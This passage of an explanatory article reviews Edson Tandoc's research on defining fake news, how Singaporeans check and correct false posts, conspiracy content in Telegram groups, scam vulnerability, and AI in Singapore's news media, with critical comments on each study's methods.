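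A real photograph with a false caption is even harder to classify. A Twitter user with about 400 followers posted pictures of buses in Austin, Texas, wrongly assuming that they were carrying people to a protest against Trump. The buses were there for a conference, but people eventually shared the post more than 370,000 times. The article calls this "misappropriation" and notes that none of the 34 studies used "fake news" for it. If the user believed the caption, the post used real photographs and was not meant to deceive, which puts it in the same category as *The Daily Show*.

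An entry on Encyclopedia.pub that cites the typology argues more broadly that the debate about defining fake news needs to look beyond types and genres. It proposes a narrow definition that would exclude advertising, jokes and satirical news, and justify the exclusion. Tandoc and his co-authors had already answered part of this criticism. They wrote that they were mapping how other scholars used the term, and that they did not consider satire fake news in the current sense. That is a fair defense of the typology, but it leaves readers who want a definition with six meanings, at least one of which Tandoc and his co-authors reject.

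The article ends by arguing that the audience helps to make fake news, and that a false story nobody believes is only fiction. This explains some odd cases, such as when *The Onion* named the North Korean leader Kim Jong Un the "sexiest man alive" and China's *People's Daily* took the joke seriously and ran a 55-page photo spread. But the rule would be inconvenient for fact-checkers, because they would have to find someone who had believed a hoax before they could call it fake news.

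Other scholars want to drop the term "fake news" because politicians and the public have stretched its meaning too far. In *War of the Words*, Tandoc and Seet took up this argument by surveying 1,015 adults in Singapore, comparing reactions to "fake news" with reactions to "misinformation", "disinformation" and "online falsehoods". Such a survey can show whether the choice of word matters to the public, but not whether scholars can use the term precisely. The 34 articles suggest that they hadn't done so.

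Researchers have cited the typology far more than anything Tandoc wrote about newsrooms early in his career. The article by Tandoc and his colleagues has 1,696 Scopus citations, according to the Ewha Womans University website, nearly five times the number it lists for "Journalism is twerking?"

### What people do with doubtful news

Ling and Tandoc also studied how readers decide what to believe. *Audiences' acts of authentication in the age of fake news* (Tandoc, Ling and colleagues, 2018) analyzed answers from 2,501 Singaporeans to open-ended survey questions. People first judged the source and the message for themselves. If that didn't settle the matter, they turned to outside resources.

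People look for outside help only once they are in doubt, so they may never give a second check to a false story that seems right at first glance. The false stories most likely to go unchecked are therefore well-made ones and those that match what the reader already thinks.

In *Diffusion of disinformation*, Tandoc, Lim and Ling (2020) studied what people do after deciding that a post is false. (This Lim is Darren Lim, not the co-author of the typology.) They used a national survey of 2,501 people, quite possibly the same one, and then interviewed 20 people to help explain the results. Most social media users in Singapore ignored the fake news posts they came across. They corrected them only when the issue mattered a great deal to them and to people they were close to.

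People can report only the false posts they recognized, so the survey can't show how they treat the ones that fool them. Still, the finding helps explain how a false story can persist in a group where many members know it is false, since they scroll past and leave it there for others to see.

In 2021, Tandoc warned in The Sunday Times article *Messaging app chat groups a catchment for Covid-19 misinformation on ivermectin, vaccines* that ignoring someone who shares fake news about COVID-19 in a family group chat can be harmful. If his own study is right, this advice has the best chance of working in families, because relatives are among the few people whom Singaporeans will correct.

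People may also keep quiet to avoid trouble. In *Telling lies together?*, Waruwu, Tandoc and colleagues argued that checking news is partly a group activity. They held five focus groups with 30 news consumers in total in Singapore, and concluded that people follow their group's norms when they check shared news and try to keep the group together. For example, an aunt's health tip is both a medical claim and a friendly gesture, and a blunt correction rejects both. Ling's earlier work on phones and small groups is consistent with this. The evidence is suggestive at best, since 30 people are too few to show how common the behavior is, and people discussing the news in front of others may be more attentive to the group than they would be alone on their phones.

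Andrew Duffy, who has also worked with Tandoc on journalism in Singapore, co-wrote both this study and the 2018 one. Both papers are about audiences, but Duffy and Tandoc usually study journalists, and their background shows in the questions they ask. Deciding whether to trust a source and whether to pass a story on used to be mainly a journalist's job. In the terms of Tandoc's earlier research, members of a group chat are gatekeepers too.

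### Telegram

Tandoc's largest listed grant was for research on Telegram, where groups can be much larger than a family chat and most members are strangers. In October 2021, The Sunday Times found at least 17 Telegram groups and channels spreading false claims about COVID-19, each with about 1,000 to 14,000 members.

*Analyzing user archetypes in Singapore's Telegram groups on COVID-19* (Ligo, Lan and colleagues, 2024) sorted users into types by how they behaved. Tandoc was one of its nine authors, along with Roy Ka-Wei Lee, Koustuv Saha and Navin Kumar. They studied groups about COVID-19 and groups about climate change, and built a model that assigns users to the types, with a precision of 0.95 for COVID-19 and 0.99 for climate change. The model was therefore good at reproducing the researchers' own categories, but its precision doesn't measure whether those were the right categories. The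 formal publication, *User archetypes and information dynamics on Telegram*, followed in May 2025.

Five of the same researchers, including Tandoc, then joined Abhay Goyal and Kumar for a study over a longer period. *Analyzing Conspiratorial Content Across Singapore-Based Telegram Groups* (Goyal, Ligo and colleagues, 2025) covers more than 10 million words posted in three groups between 2021 and 2025. The main themes were control by elites, the risks of vaccines and "globalist" plans. Most users rarely posted such material, and a small, very active minority posted most of it, often by forwarding messages to several groups. The content lasted 6.8 days on average, so a fact-check that takes two weeks would usually come too late.

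The program that picked out the conspiratorial messages was mediocre. It had an F1 score of 0.74, where 1 means no missed messages and no false flags, and an expert check put the accuracy of its labels at 72 percent. The finding about the minority may still hold, but it needs a comparison to show whether conspiracy theories are more concentrated than other subjects. In most large chat groups, a few people write most of the messages on any subject. Goyal and colleagues recommend faster responses and monitoring focused on users, but with labels this unreliable, a single flagged message would be poor evidence against anyone.

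Tandoc has emphasized anonymity in his public comments on Telegram. In The Straits Times' *Why is Telegram so popular*, he said that the app plays a large role in spreading misinformation "because there is no mechanism of accountability", and gave anti-vaccination groups as an example. Anonymity is probably part of the explanation, but people also pass false claims around in family chats, where everyone knows who sent what. His research with Ling suggests that people are more willing to object to a relative's post than to a stranger's, and that knowing the sender can make them gentler when they do object.

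In November 2025, Tandoc presented a project on the public sphere, which was also the subject of the largest claim in his 2010 article with Skoric. They had made that claim without measuring how citizens talked to one another. Tandoc and Tan (2025) set out to measure this in *Group Chats or Groupthink?*, using more than 800,000 messages from two of Singapore's largest Telegram groups, all from a single month.

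Tandoc and Pheng Khai Tan examined how diverse the networks were, how toxic the discussion was and how far people gave reasons for their views. These are much better tests of a public sphere than the number of press conferences. A diverse network may also be more toxic than a uniform one, because people who disagree may be ruder to one another than people who all distrust vaccines.

### Scams

Tandoc told NTU in 2025 that he planned to keep studying new technology in journalism and the growing threats of disinformation and scams. Shruti Malviya, Zhang Hao Goh, Benjamin J. Li and Tandoc surveyed 992 social media users in Singapore for *Scammed and misinformed?* (2026), which studied the overlap between people who fall for fake news and people who fall for scams.

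They started from lifestyle-exposure theory, an idea from research on crime that people's routines affect their chances of becoming victims. Someone who often walks home late at night, for example, is more likely to be mugged. Online, by the same reasoning, people who use social media more would see more false stories and fraudulent offers, and so be more likely to fall for them. The researchers also tested whether people's confidence in their ability to spot falsehoods changes these links. A confident person may be good at spotting scams or may have stopped being careful, so the effect could go either way.

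Surveys will tend to undercount victims of fake news more than victims of scams, and a study of the overlap between the two groups has to allow for this. People who send money to a fake online shop usually find out when the goods don't arrive, but people who believe a false story may go on believing it for years and sincerely tell a researcher that they have never been fooled. Confident people may be especially likely to do this.

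### AI and the news in Singapore

In his recent work on journalism, Tandoc again studies newsrooms, this time looking at generative AI instead of traffic dashboards. *Journalism and AI*, the announcement of a talk in a 2025–26 seminar series at the Université libre de Bruxelles, summarizes this research in Singapore and across Asia. According to the summary, journalists worry about quality and ethics, while media companies focus on efficiency and cost. Tandoc had seen a similar split in American newsrooms in 2013.

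According to the same summary, readers accept AI-generated news, but it's unclear whether they welcome it or just don't care. The difference matters to publishers because readers who welcome AI-written news might pay for it. Tandoc, Seth Seet, Vanessa Xinyi Chan and Penny Ju Onn Wong have also studied one possible influence on these attitudes. Their paper *Exploring AI identity* examines how Singapore's news sites describe AI that communicates with people, including how far they treat it as a social actor instead of a tool.

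ULB's announcement also confirms that Tandoc became chair of the ICA's Journalism Studies Division, and lists him as the Wee Kim Wee Endowed Professor in Communication Studies. The program for his November 2025 Telegram talk lists him as "President's Chair Professor". He may have changed titles or hold both.

His most regular public writing on Singapore's media is for the annual *Digital News Report*. He wrote the latest country page, the Reuters Institute's *Singapore* (2026), with Lydia Cheng and Matthew Chew. The polling company YouGov surveyed 2,000 people there in January and February 2026, according to the local news site Stomp (2026). Eleven percent said they got news from AI chatbots, compared with 59 percent from social media and 40 percent from television. Seventeen percent pay for online news.

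News organizations are adopting AI while they cut back elsewhere. The Straits Times' publisher added an AI-powered newsfeed and short article summaries to its website and app in 2025, and closed *The New Paper*, a tabloid founded in 1988. The state-owned broadcaster Mediacorp announced 93 layoffs, but its news channel CNA has set up an investigative unit that uses AI to report on disinformation. The page doesn't list AI as a cause of the cuts, and Singapore's publishers have had many other reasons to save money, including the long decline of print and television.

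Tandoc and his co-authors also describe how Singapore's government deals with false and harmful content. In November 2025, the country passed an online safety law to help victims of harms such as deepfake abuse, the use of AI to make fake images or video of a real person. Critics objected to the government's growing power to order platforms to remove material. An older law, the Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act (POFMA), lets the government order corrections to content it considers erroneous. In the typology's terms, such an order depends on the content's factual basis, as judged by the government, not on whether the author meant to deceive anyone.

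The authorities issued several of these orders after the May 2025 election, including to The Online Citizen, an independent site known for political commentary. Since July 2023 the site has also had to carry an official warning to visitors. Of the survey respondents who knew The Online Citizen, 41 percent trusted it, three points more than a year earlier. The Reuters Institute treats changes of two points or less as noise, so the rise is small but probably real. CNA and The Straits Times remain far ahead, at 78 and 77 percent. The warning may well have put some readers off, while others could take it as a sign of independence, but a trust score can't show how much either reaction affected the result.
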